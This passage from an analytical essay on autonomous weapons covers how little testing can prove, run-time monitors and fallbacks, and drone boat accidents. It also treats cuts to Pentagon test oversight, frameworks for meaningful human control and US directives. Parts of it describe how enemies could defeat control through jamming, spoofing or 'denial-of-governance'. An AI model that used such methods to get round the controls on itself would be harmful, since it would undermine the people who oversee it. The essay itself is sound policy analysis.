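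The enemy can also choose the conditions after the tests are over. Suppose a certain kind of smoke occurs in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. About three of 3,000 faultless trials would include it, too few to rule out a 63 percent failure rate in that smoke. If an enemy learned to produce it every time, the weapon could fail in more than half of its attacks, even though the tests had put an upper limit of 0.1 percent on its failure rate.

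### Simulation, live trials and proof

Engineers can run large numbers of trials in simulation, but simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none. Three million faultless simulated missions would put the failure rate inside the simulator below one in a million. But if 1 percent of real missions involve something the simulator leaves out, the real failure rate could still be about 1 percent, however many more simulations the engineers run.

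Live trials include the real sensors, weather and crews, but there are far fewer of them. Even if all 42 flights in the pursuit experiment with small drones had been faultless, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 7 percent. Safety rules also keep testers from trying a live weapon in a crowded street. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a campaign group, describes operational testing as a check on whether a weapon will be useful in combat, as well as whether it meets its technical specification. Such a test can therefore show that the specification itself is wrong.

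In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input, such as never sending a firing signal after its timer has run out. The proof covers even inputs that an enemy might choose, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. But engineers have to state the property exactly. Nobody can define a school bus in terms of pixels, so engineers can't prove that a recogniser will never mistake one for a troop carrier. Sofia and colleagues add that existing safety standards were not designed for functions that a system learns.

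### A monitor, a switch and a simple fallback

With run-time monitoring, engineers add simpler software that can overrule the complicated software during the flight. They don't try to prove that the complicated software is safe.

Suppose a neural network steers a drone within a permitted area. Many times a second, a monitor reads the drone's position and velocity and calculates whether it could turn back before the boundary with room to spare. If so, a switch passes the network's command to the controls. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback, a short program that makes a tight turn and flies the drone away from the boundary.

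A drone flying at 30 m/s with a maximum sideways acceleration of 10 m/s² has a minimum turning radius of 30²/10 = 90 m. If switching to the fallback takes half a second, the drone flies another 15 m. If its position estimate could be off by up to 20 m, the fallback must take over at least 125 m before the boundary. Engineers can check this calculation without understanding the network.

Monitoring can also greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose 3,000 faultless missions show that the main software fails less than once in 1,000. Testers then cause 300 failures on purpose to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent, and run the fallback 300 times to show that it fails in fewer than 1 percent. Combining the three limits gives an overall rate of about 1 in 50,000. Testers would need 150,000 faultless missions to show this directly, compared with 3,600 trials here. (The chance that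 all three limits hold is somewhat lower than 95 percent.)

The saving depends on the monitor and the main software failing independently. If both use the same satellite receiver, spoofing can mislead both. The deliberate failures must also resemble the real ones. A monitor is well suited to limits on place, height and time, but checking whether the target is right would take a second recogniser, which would make errors of its own.

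The fallback has to be safe too, which is harder for an armed drone than for a car that can pull over. Over open sea, the drone can ditch in the water. Over a town, coming down at once could kill people, so it may be safer to fly on to empty ground. In the last two seconds of an attack dive, it may only have time to disarm its warhead, and it would still hit at full speed and leave unexploded material behind. A fallback that covers all three situations needs a map and a reliable position fix, so it is no longer very simple.

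Sofia and colleagues also want the software to adjust how much risk it accepts during a mission. This would let more missions continue. But trials with a strict risk limit don't show how often the weapon fails after its software has loosened that limit.

### Drone boats that stopped and drone boats that didn't

A drone boat that stops automatically can still endanger other vessels. In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and idled automatically, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* on the blog Law in Action. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the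 next day. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately.

On 23 June, a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and rescuers recovered him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* says the drone boat had reportedly received an inadvertent command.

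In July, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and quoted a person with direct knowledge, who blamed this accident and the one in June on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If that is right, testing each component separately could have missed the fault.

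The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, so the pause doesn't show that L3Harris caused either accident.

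Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed that November in Air Force tests in Florida, one after diving 8,000 feet. The company called such incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. If Altius had flown 2,000 hours without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one per 670 hours. Anduril did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed.

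Anduril also defended failure as an essential part of development. Hart, in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, similarly argues that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield. In *Anduril CEO*, an interview with Albergotti (2025), chief executive Brian Schimpf accused established defence contractors of trying to undermine the company.

Hart is right that engineers learn from crashes, and a company that never reports one may not be testing hard enough. But each repair creates a new version, so the count of faultless trials has to restart wherever the repair could have changed the weapon's behaviour. Although a long history of failures and fixes is evidence of hard work, it does not show that the latest version is reliable.

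Later trials went better, by the makers' accounts. The shipbuilder HII delivered two drone boats in December 2025, and they passed tests that included degraded conditions, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test*. In autumn 2026, Anduril and HD Hyundai demonstrated a 368-ton autonomous vessel near Long Beach for about three and a half hours. The companies said the trial included emergency responses to system failures, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. A trial of that length without a failure can rule out only failure rates higher than about one every 70 minutes.

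The Navy has meanwhile begun to use such vessels. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported the first deployment of a medium-sized one in October. Four months earlier, GAO had released a public version of a classified 2025 report on the Navy's autonomous systems. GAO said the Navy must improve its process for developing them, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*.

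### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the cut by describing some of the office's functions as redundant and as obstacles to rapid deployment.

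The size of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office depends on whether it is measured from actual staff or authorised positions. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a cut of about half from a staff of 94. GAO starts from 126 authorised civilian positions, of which the order left 30. Staffing had risen to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises GAO's audit.

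The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny. More worrying, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track to fielding. Staff also told GAO that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which testers need for any weapon meant to work through jamming. GAO concluded that the changes had left the office less able to oversee tests, but it did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result.

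In 2026, the office also took its public reports offline, including some that had been available for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports the official explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real risk, but removing the reports makes it harder for outsiders to check a manufacturer's claims.

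Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In September 2026 he launched Project Agincourt to speed up the military's adoption of autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders want a new command for such systems to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

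The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk. The letter gave no date for starting operational testing. The National Law Review lists a joint task force as responsible for both operational testing and deployment, and a Senate bill would give a proposed robotics command its own authority to test. Combining these roles allows faults to be fixed sooner, but it also gives the people who want the weapon in service a say in whether it has passed.

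Combat is the most realistic test because a real enemy takes part in it. Counting hits in combat is a good way to choose effective weapons, but a poor way to detect rare, serious errors. Suppose two drones each fly 500 missions, and the first hits its target 70 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. That is enough missions to make the difference clear. Suppose also that the first drone attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 missions on average, and the second once in 10,000. The first drone still has a 61 percent chance of finishing its 500 missions without a single wrong attack. If that happens, the army would probably scale up the more dangerous drone and have no sign of the danger.

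### How reliable is reliable enough?

People who agree on a weapon's failure rate may still disagree about whether to use it. One possible standard is that it do no worse than the weapons it replaces. Armies can compare duds and misses fairly easily, but weapons with the same failure rate may do different amounts of harm, because a searching drone can mistakenly hit something much further from the intended target than a shell can.

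A trained soldier is a more natural comparison for a weapon that selects targets, because the software takes over a decision that a soldier used to make. But, as with the Patriot crews, no comparable error rates are available. Software that only matches the soldier's error rate may also not be reliable enough. If both attack a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, an army that uses the software to carry out ten times as many attacks will attack ten times as many wrong targets.

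That is a reason to require these weapons to be more reliable than humans. Another is that identical software can fail in every weapon at once. The objection is that demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than 1 in 1,000, takes 30,000 trials without a failure. An army that can't run that many would have to keep its present weapons, even if those harm more people.

Wood and colleagues argue that whether the use of a system is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of that use than on the system itself. A single reliability figure for all autonomous weapons would not reflect this. A gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a ship on an empty sea is likely to do less harm when it makes an error than a drone that searches beside a town.

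The strongest case for lowering the bar is that delay costs lives too. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks a month and its present weapon harms bystanders in 2 percent of them. A new weapon has an 80 percent chance of lowering this to 1 percent and a 20 percent chance of raising it to 5 percent. Over 24 months, the expected number of attacks that harm bystanders is:

| Policy | Harmful attacks |
|---|---|
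| Keep the present weapon | 480 |
| Field the new one at once and never check it | 432 |
| Test for six months, then choose the better one | 336 |
| Field it at once, then choose the better one after two months | 300 |

The last policy does best, which supports the argument for speed. It would lose its advantage over testing first if the army took more than eight months to discover that the new weapon was worse, or if the new weapon had more than a 50 percent chance of being worse. The argument therefore holds only if the army investigates what its weapons hit, including in places it doesn't control, and withdraws weapons that perform badly. If a drone loses its video link before impact and nobody visits the site afterwards, the army may record a strike on a bus as a success.

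## What human control can consist of when nobody can reach the weapon

When an army loses its link to a drone, it can no longer see what the drone is about to hit or call off the strike. Any control people still have comes from what they knew and decided beforehand. Whether that can amount to meaningful human control depends on how the term is defined.

### From single attacks to human reasons

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) is an early statement of the idea. The British campaign group was responding to a Ministry of Defence note on unmanned aircraft, which had called it "only a small technical step" to let an aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. Article 36 argued that people must control each individual attack. They must know about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a particular object has been identified as a target. An operator must start the attack by a positive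 act, and those responsible must answer for the outcome. The group acknowledged that somebody will always set some parameters for a mission, but wrote that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control".

Article 36's list doesn't include a recall order, though the group did not offer the list as complete. A pilot who picks a truck on his screen meets every item, even if the link fails a second later. When a drone finds a truck by itself, nobody knows why it chose that truck. Article 36's test therefore depends mainly on who chose the target, and much less on whether anyone can still stop the attack.

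People then began using the phrase without specifying what humans should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that "control" could now refer to a weapon system, its critical functions or individual attacks. For example, a captain who can switch off an automatic gun controls the gun but doesn't choose each target. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) tied control to the use of force "in particular places and at particular points in time".

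Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose a philosophical theory of meaningful human control. They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the way of deciding, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

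The tracking condition requires the people and the machine together to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Whether they meet it depends on what would happen if the facts were different, such as whether the system would register children at the target and whether the attack would then change. A good record is not enough to show this, because a system can perform well by relying on the wrong features. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It did well on photographs like those it had learned from, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

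The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects. This understanding can come before the event. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

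### Both tests after the link has failed

Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a military truck 500 m away, and jamming then cuts the link. If the truck had been an ambulance, the pilot would have seen this and not locked on. But if a child runs up to the truck during the last 18 seconds of flight, the drone still attacks. The attack tracks the reasons that were visible when the pilot chose the target, but not any that appear later.

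A drone that searches by itself does worse, because its software responds only to what its designers put into the target description and the abort rules. If a truck that matches the description carries wounded soldiers, or its crew is trying to surrender, the commander would want to spare it, but no part of the system reacts to these facts unless somebody foresaw them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not respond to every possible reason and that people may have to set a threshold for how reliably it responds, but they leave the level open. Their test is therefore hard to apply to the locked-on drone, where the dispute is whether 18 unresponsive seconds are acceptable. Their successors haven't settled the matter. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to turn both conditions into properties engineers can design for, notes that people who agree on the need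 for control often disagree about what makes it meaningful.

Tracing is still possible after the link is lost. A commander who knows that jamming is likely, and that the drone will then continue, is like the driver who chose to drink. Tracing fails when knowledge and responsibility lie with different people. Suppose programmers know that their software mistakes tractors for gun carriages, but assume that commanders will keep the drone away from farmland. The commanders accept responsibility for the launch but have never heard of the problem. Then nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility that tracing requires, even if the link works.

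Commanders would have to learn a lot for training to solve this problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before launch. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. The two philosophers doubt that commanders will manage this just because official procedures require it.

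A weapon can pass both tests and still be used to commit a crime. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the attack follows his reasons and he can answer for it. Meaningful human control in this sense makes it possible to hold someone responsible for an attack, whether or not the attack is right.

### Limits set before launch

If a drone can't respond to new reasons, its owner can still limit how many arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a city that could build separate lanes because self-driving cars can't cope with cyclists. An army can rarely rebuild a battlefield, but it can limit where, for how long, how often and against what a weapon may attack.

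Suppose an area contains 0.5 objects per square kilometre that resemble the target, and the software wrongly accepts 2 percent of them. A drone that searches 40 km² passes 20 lookalikes, so the expected number of wrong matches is

0.5 × 40 × 0.02 = 0.4 per mission.

If the weapon searches only 5 km², the expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.05 per mission. If errors are independent, about 5 percent of missions over this area produce at least one wrong match, compared with about 33 percent over the larger area.

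A smaller search area improves the ratio of right matches to wrong ones only if the commander knows where to put it. If one real target is equally likely to be anywhere in the 40 km², confining the drone to 5 km² cuts both right and wrong matches to an eighth, so the ratio stays the same. If scouts have traced the target to those 5 km², the commander keeps all the right matches and still avoids seven eighths of the wrong ones.

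Time matters even in a small area, because traffic keeps bringing in new objects. If ten lookalikes an hour drive through the 5 km², a drone that circles there for two hours meets more of them than a drone that crosses the whole 40 km² once.

| Search | Lookalikes met | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km², one pass | 20 | 0.4 |
| 5 km², one pass | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 km², two hours, ten arrivals an hour | 22.5 | 0.45 |
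| 40 km², one pass, a target type with a tenth of the lookalikes | 2 | 0.04 |

The last row shows the effect of restricting the type of target. A transmitting military radar resembles few civilian objects, whereas a truck resembles many. In this example, restricting the weapon to radars over the full 40 km² helps slightly more than shrinking the area to an eighth, but it doesn't help an army that needs to stop trucks.

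A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from a repeated mistake, though it doesn't make any single attack more accurate. Article 36 wrote that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration. Suppose 20 drones with the same software all mistake a certain kind of tractor for a gun carriage. If they must stop after two attacks in total until somebody has looked at the results, they can destroy at most two tractors. Jamming can prevent the drones from sharing a count of their attacks, so the army has to divide the allowance before launch, for example by arming only two of the 20 for one attack each.

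### Permission that lapses in flight

Planners set these limits once, before launch. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the weapon's permission to attack, meaning the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input, should also change during the flight. If a required condition fails, such as when the position estimate becomes unreliable or the target track breaks up, the permission should shrink at once. It should expand again only after valid evidence has persisted for some time, an independent source has confirmed that evidence, or an operator has renewed the permission.

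Making permission to attack harder to regain than to lose keeps it from switching on and off with small changes in confidence. Suppose software may attack whenever it is at least 80 percent confident of the target, and successive readings are 82, 79, 81, 78 and 83 percent. Its permission changes four times in five readings. If permission instead lapses below 80 percent and returns only after five readings in a row above 90 percent, it lapses at the second reading and stays off for the other three. Engineers call this difference between thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to avoid constant switching.

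An enemy can also exploit flicker. Suppose decoys and interference leave a 10 percent chance that any single reading looks clean. If one clean reading restores the permission, 30 readings will restore it 96 percent of the time. If the rule requires five clean readings in a row, and the readings are independent, the chance over the same 30 readings falls below 0.03 percent. Real readings taken moments apart resemble each other, so the benefit would be smaller. That is a good reason to ask for confirmation from a different kind of sensor as well.

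Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence it was based on. In the earlier case, where a locked-on truck disappears under trees and two similar trucks come out, the pilot's permission applied only to one continuous track. It would end when the track broke, so the drone would not be allowed to pick one of the two trucks.

Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and so create a sanctuary. He replies that leaving the permission unchanged doesn't defeat the jamming and only "converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed, so it might still navigate, watch, follow a target or return. It might also keep attacking some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

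This answers part of the objection. A drone that may only watch is more useful than one that has landed, but the target is still intact, and an enemy who can degrade every sensor at once can still create a sanctuary from attack. Whether to accept this limitation depends on weighing wrong attacks against lost right ones, as does the choice of a lost-link rule. Oktenli reports no trial of his proposal. Testing it could be inexpensive, though, because testers could record the permission during simulated jamming and check whether it returned too early.

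### What a supervisor adds while the link works

The case for keeping a person in contact with the weapon depends on that person noticing mistakes. People may rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject advice that is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft. They gave a first answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some participants read that their adviser was highly competent, and others read that it was less competent.

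People with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected the results. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and didn't train anyone, so their results don't show that a short course on AI could make an operator worse. People with a little knowledge may have differed from the others in other ways.

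Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This result is encouraging because there were reasons to expect the opposite, such as the pressure on officers to decide quickly.

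The comparison can't show that military training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited. They answered in May 2025, about two years after the paper on the public sample appeared, and by then many more people had used AI. The survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, also couldn't reproduce the fear and fatigue of war or the time pressure on the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003.

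Automation bias remains a problem even when software improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and an alert operator catches 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. An improved version makes only 20 mistakes, but the operator now catches just 20 percent of them, so 16 get through. The software makes 80 percent fewer mistakes, but the number that get through falls by only 20 percent.

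An inattentive supervisor has the same effect as a bad link. In the earlier off-switch example, jamming 60 percent of the vetoes cut the average value of a mission from 7 to 3.4. The value falls by the same amount if the link is perfect but the operator fails to veto 60 percent of the wrong targets. An army may therefore gain very little from spending heavily on a jam-resistant link if it gives each operator too many drones to watch.

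Distrusting a system can be just as harmful as trusting it too much. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

### Putting a number on control

If control comes in degrees, it should be possible to score it. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, rate a weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state that uses it understands it (U), can predict its actions (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit its decisions afterwards (A). Their total is

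0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.

They designed it for software that attacks computer networks, but the five questions apply equally well to a drone.

If nobody can override the weapon, the override score O is 0 and the total can't exceed 0.70. For a drone without a link, the realistic maximum is lower. The time score depends on how long the owner has to respond after seeing an action and before it becomes irreversible, so it is also 0 if nobody can see what the drone does. If the drone's records are destroyed with it, the audit score is 0 too, and the total is at most 0.50 even with perfect understanding and prediction.

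Nayak and colleagues set a pass mark that rises with the chance that a target is civilian. If the most civilian-looking target has an 85 percent chance of being civilian, the pass mark is 0.875. Their rubric gives 0.5 for override if the abort channel may be unavailable in operation, which is true of any radio link that an enemy might jam. A weapon with such a link would total only 0.85 even with full marks on everything else, so it would fall short of the 0.875 needed to pass.

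At a 60 percent chance, however, the pass mark drops to 0.70, and a weapon that nobody can override could just reach it, because a sum lets strength in one area offset a complete failure in another. To prevent this, Nayak and colleagues also require a minimum for each question. The minimum for override is about 0.93, so a weapon without an override fails however high its total is.

The scores are also less precise than they look. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative. In three separate runs, a language model applying the rubric scored a hypothetical well-governed system between 0.80 and 0.82, while the paper scores it 0.91. The pass mark is 0.875, so the system passes on the paper's score and fails on the model's.

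*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a framework for military systems built on language models. It uses the lowest of six measures, so high values on the others can't hide a failure. The measures include whether the system responds to corrections and how recently it exchanged information with its operator. Suppose the measure of contact falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 60 seconds of silence. After 24 seconds it drops below 0.6, and the rules then allow only reversible actions, which excludes a strike. After 48 seconds it drops below 0.2, and the system may only carry out a predefined safe behaviour.

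Taking the minimum makes the score a better warning, but it also lets anyone who can jam the weapon shut it down. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests varying the thresholds within approved ranges and keeping them secret. That would make the weapon harder for the enemy to manipulate, but also somewhat harder for its own operators to predict. Nobody has yet calibrated the six measures on real systems.

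### Must control last until impact?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, holds that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. A stricter view requires someone to be able to stop the attack until the last moment. Both views address the possibility that an attack will become wrong after planners have set the weapon's limits. For example, limits on area or target type don't protect a crew that surrenders. Taken literally, though, the stricter view would also forbid the locked-on drone and older missiles that guide themselves after launch. It also assumes a more attentive supervisor than armies may be able to provide.

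The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that sound planning can provide enough human control. In his view, commanders who follow a targeting procedure such as NATO's will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who ignore the procedure are clearly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that present procedures are good enough for future weapons. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people prepare "advance control directives" before they deploy a system. A written directive would at least record what its author knew and wanted.

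Delegation within limits fits Chin and colleagues' idea that control exists at several levels and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a pilot can lose control of a drone's steering while the commander still gets the result he wanted. Like the comparison with shells, this argument is convincing for the last 18 seconds of a flight but much less convincing for a two-hour search near a busy road, unless very few other things look like that type of target.

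Some argue that a machine can carry out a commander's intent better than a tired operator can. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a hypothetical arrow with stabilisers that return it to the path its archer programmed. No human controls the arrow in flight, but it still follows human intent. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* explains that the United States prefers to speak of human "judgment" for a related reason, which is that an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but exercises little judgment.

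Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource. Suppose an officer can concentrate for one hour. That allows 18 seconds for each of 200 approvals, or six minutes for each of ten mission plans. Six minutes is enough time to ask where the scouts last saw the target and what else drives along the road there. If the link to the weapon will probably fail anyway, the hour is better spent on the plans.

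But the arrow follows only the part of the archer's intent that he could program, which is its path. Commanders also have intentions they never write down because they don't expect to need them. Wood and Rebera point out that a system may correctly identify a lawful target and still miss the reasons for sparing it. Operator fatigue isn't a good reason to remove a working veto either. In the earlier example, the veto was worth keeping until the operator made the wrong decision about 46 percent of the time. An army whose operators are wrong that often should replace them or give them more rest.

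## What governments require of reliability and control

A commander can limit where a drone searches, for how long and for what, but does not have to unless a rule requires it. More than a century ago, long before people worried about machines making decisions, governments wrote the first rules for weapons that nobody can call back.

One example can be used to compare the old rules with the new ones. An operator picks out an army truck in a scout's video and sends a drone on a 20-minute flight to attack it. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the link, and the drone continues, as it is programmed to do when it loses contact. Meanwhile, villagers climb into the truck to escape the fighting. The operator would call off the attack if she could see them and contact the drone.

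### Mines and torpedoes

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. It also forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Engineers could meet both conditions with simple machinery, such as a valve that floods a torpedo at the end of its run, and lawyers did not have to decide whether a torpedo was autonomous to apply the rules.

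The torpedo rule would not protect the villagers, because it applies only after a miss and the drone doesn't miss. The mine rule comes closer, since its one-hour limit starts when somebody loses control of the weapon. An hour is a short time for a drifting mine, but the drone needs only ten more minutes to reach its target. A one-minute limit would stop this attack, but at 100 km/h it would also stop every attack on a genuine target more than 1.7 km inside a jammed area.

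In 1996, states adopted a similar rule with numerical limits in the amended mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. No more than 10 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up mechanism must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than 1 in 1,000 of all the mines still work after 120 days. If 10 percent fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail up to once in 100 times.

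A manufacturer can check such figures because mines are cheap enough to test by the thousand. However, the figures limit only the danger that remains after a mine has served its purpose, and a mine that kills a farmer on its second day may comply with both. They would make no difference to the drone on its way to the truck, but a similar rule could be useful for drones that come down in a field without exploding.

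### The Pentagon's directive

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. In the 2023 text, the department requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", a much more demanding standard than good average accuracy. The department also counts failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys as failures of the weapon, so a manufacturer can't dismiss a wrong strike as the enemy's doing.

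But the directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability, such as the mines protocol's 1 in 1,000. It puts the under secretary for research in charge of work on such thresholds.

The requirement to break off an attack that can't be finished within the intended time and area doesn't protect the villagers either, because the drone reaches the intended place on time. The same clause mentions other "environmental and operational constraints". The directive leaves a commander free to decide whether a working communications link is one of them, and if she decides it is, the drone would have to break off when the jamming began.

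The US Defense Department's policy also requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean a person must approve every attack, though even some officers have read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel responsible for work on drone defences who made this claim in 2021, and calls him "simply wrong". The paper predates the policy's 2023 revision, which didn't add such a rule. In the truck case, the operator did exercise judgment, and it was sound given the facts she had.

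Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", which would include the villagers. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are exempt from this review, so the drone in the example would not need it. If the drone also had a mode for finding trucks by itself, it would need approval, even if crews rarely used that mode. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if it will face substantially different countermeasures. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

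Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. The criticism is fair if the aim is to guarantee human control until impact, which the directive isn't designed to do. But the directive is more useful as a set of questions for engineers than its critics acknowledge, provided that somebody checks the answers.

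Some evidence suggests that the checking is patchy. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of ten officials developing ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which carries less force than a directive. The sample is also tiny, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. A more solid finding is that the office teaching the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

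### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by late November, so the 2023 version is still the public standard. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders know little about how it applies the policy.

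The people revising the directive have to reconcile reliability, robustness and controllability, all of which the memorandum requires without ranking them. It defines a system as reliable if it performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robust if it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it. By these definitions, the drone that flies on to the truck is reliable and robust but not controllable for its last ten minutes. A revised directive could rank the three properties, for example by requiring a working link for some classes of target and not for others.

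The White House argues in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, that AI can protect troops and allow precise operations that harm fewer civilians. If so, delay leads to more deaths, but in the earlier comparison of testing policies, speed was better only where the army checks its strikes afterwards.

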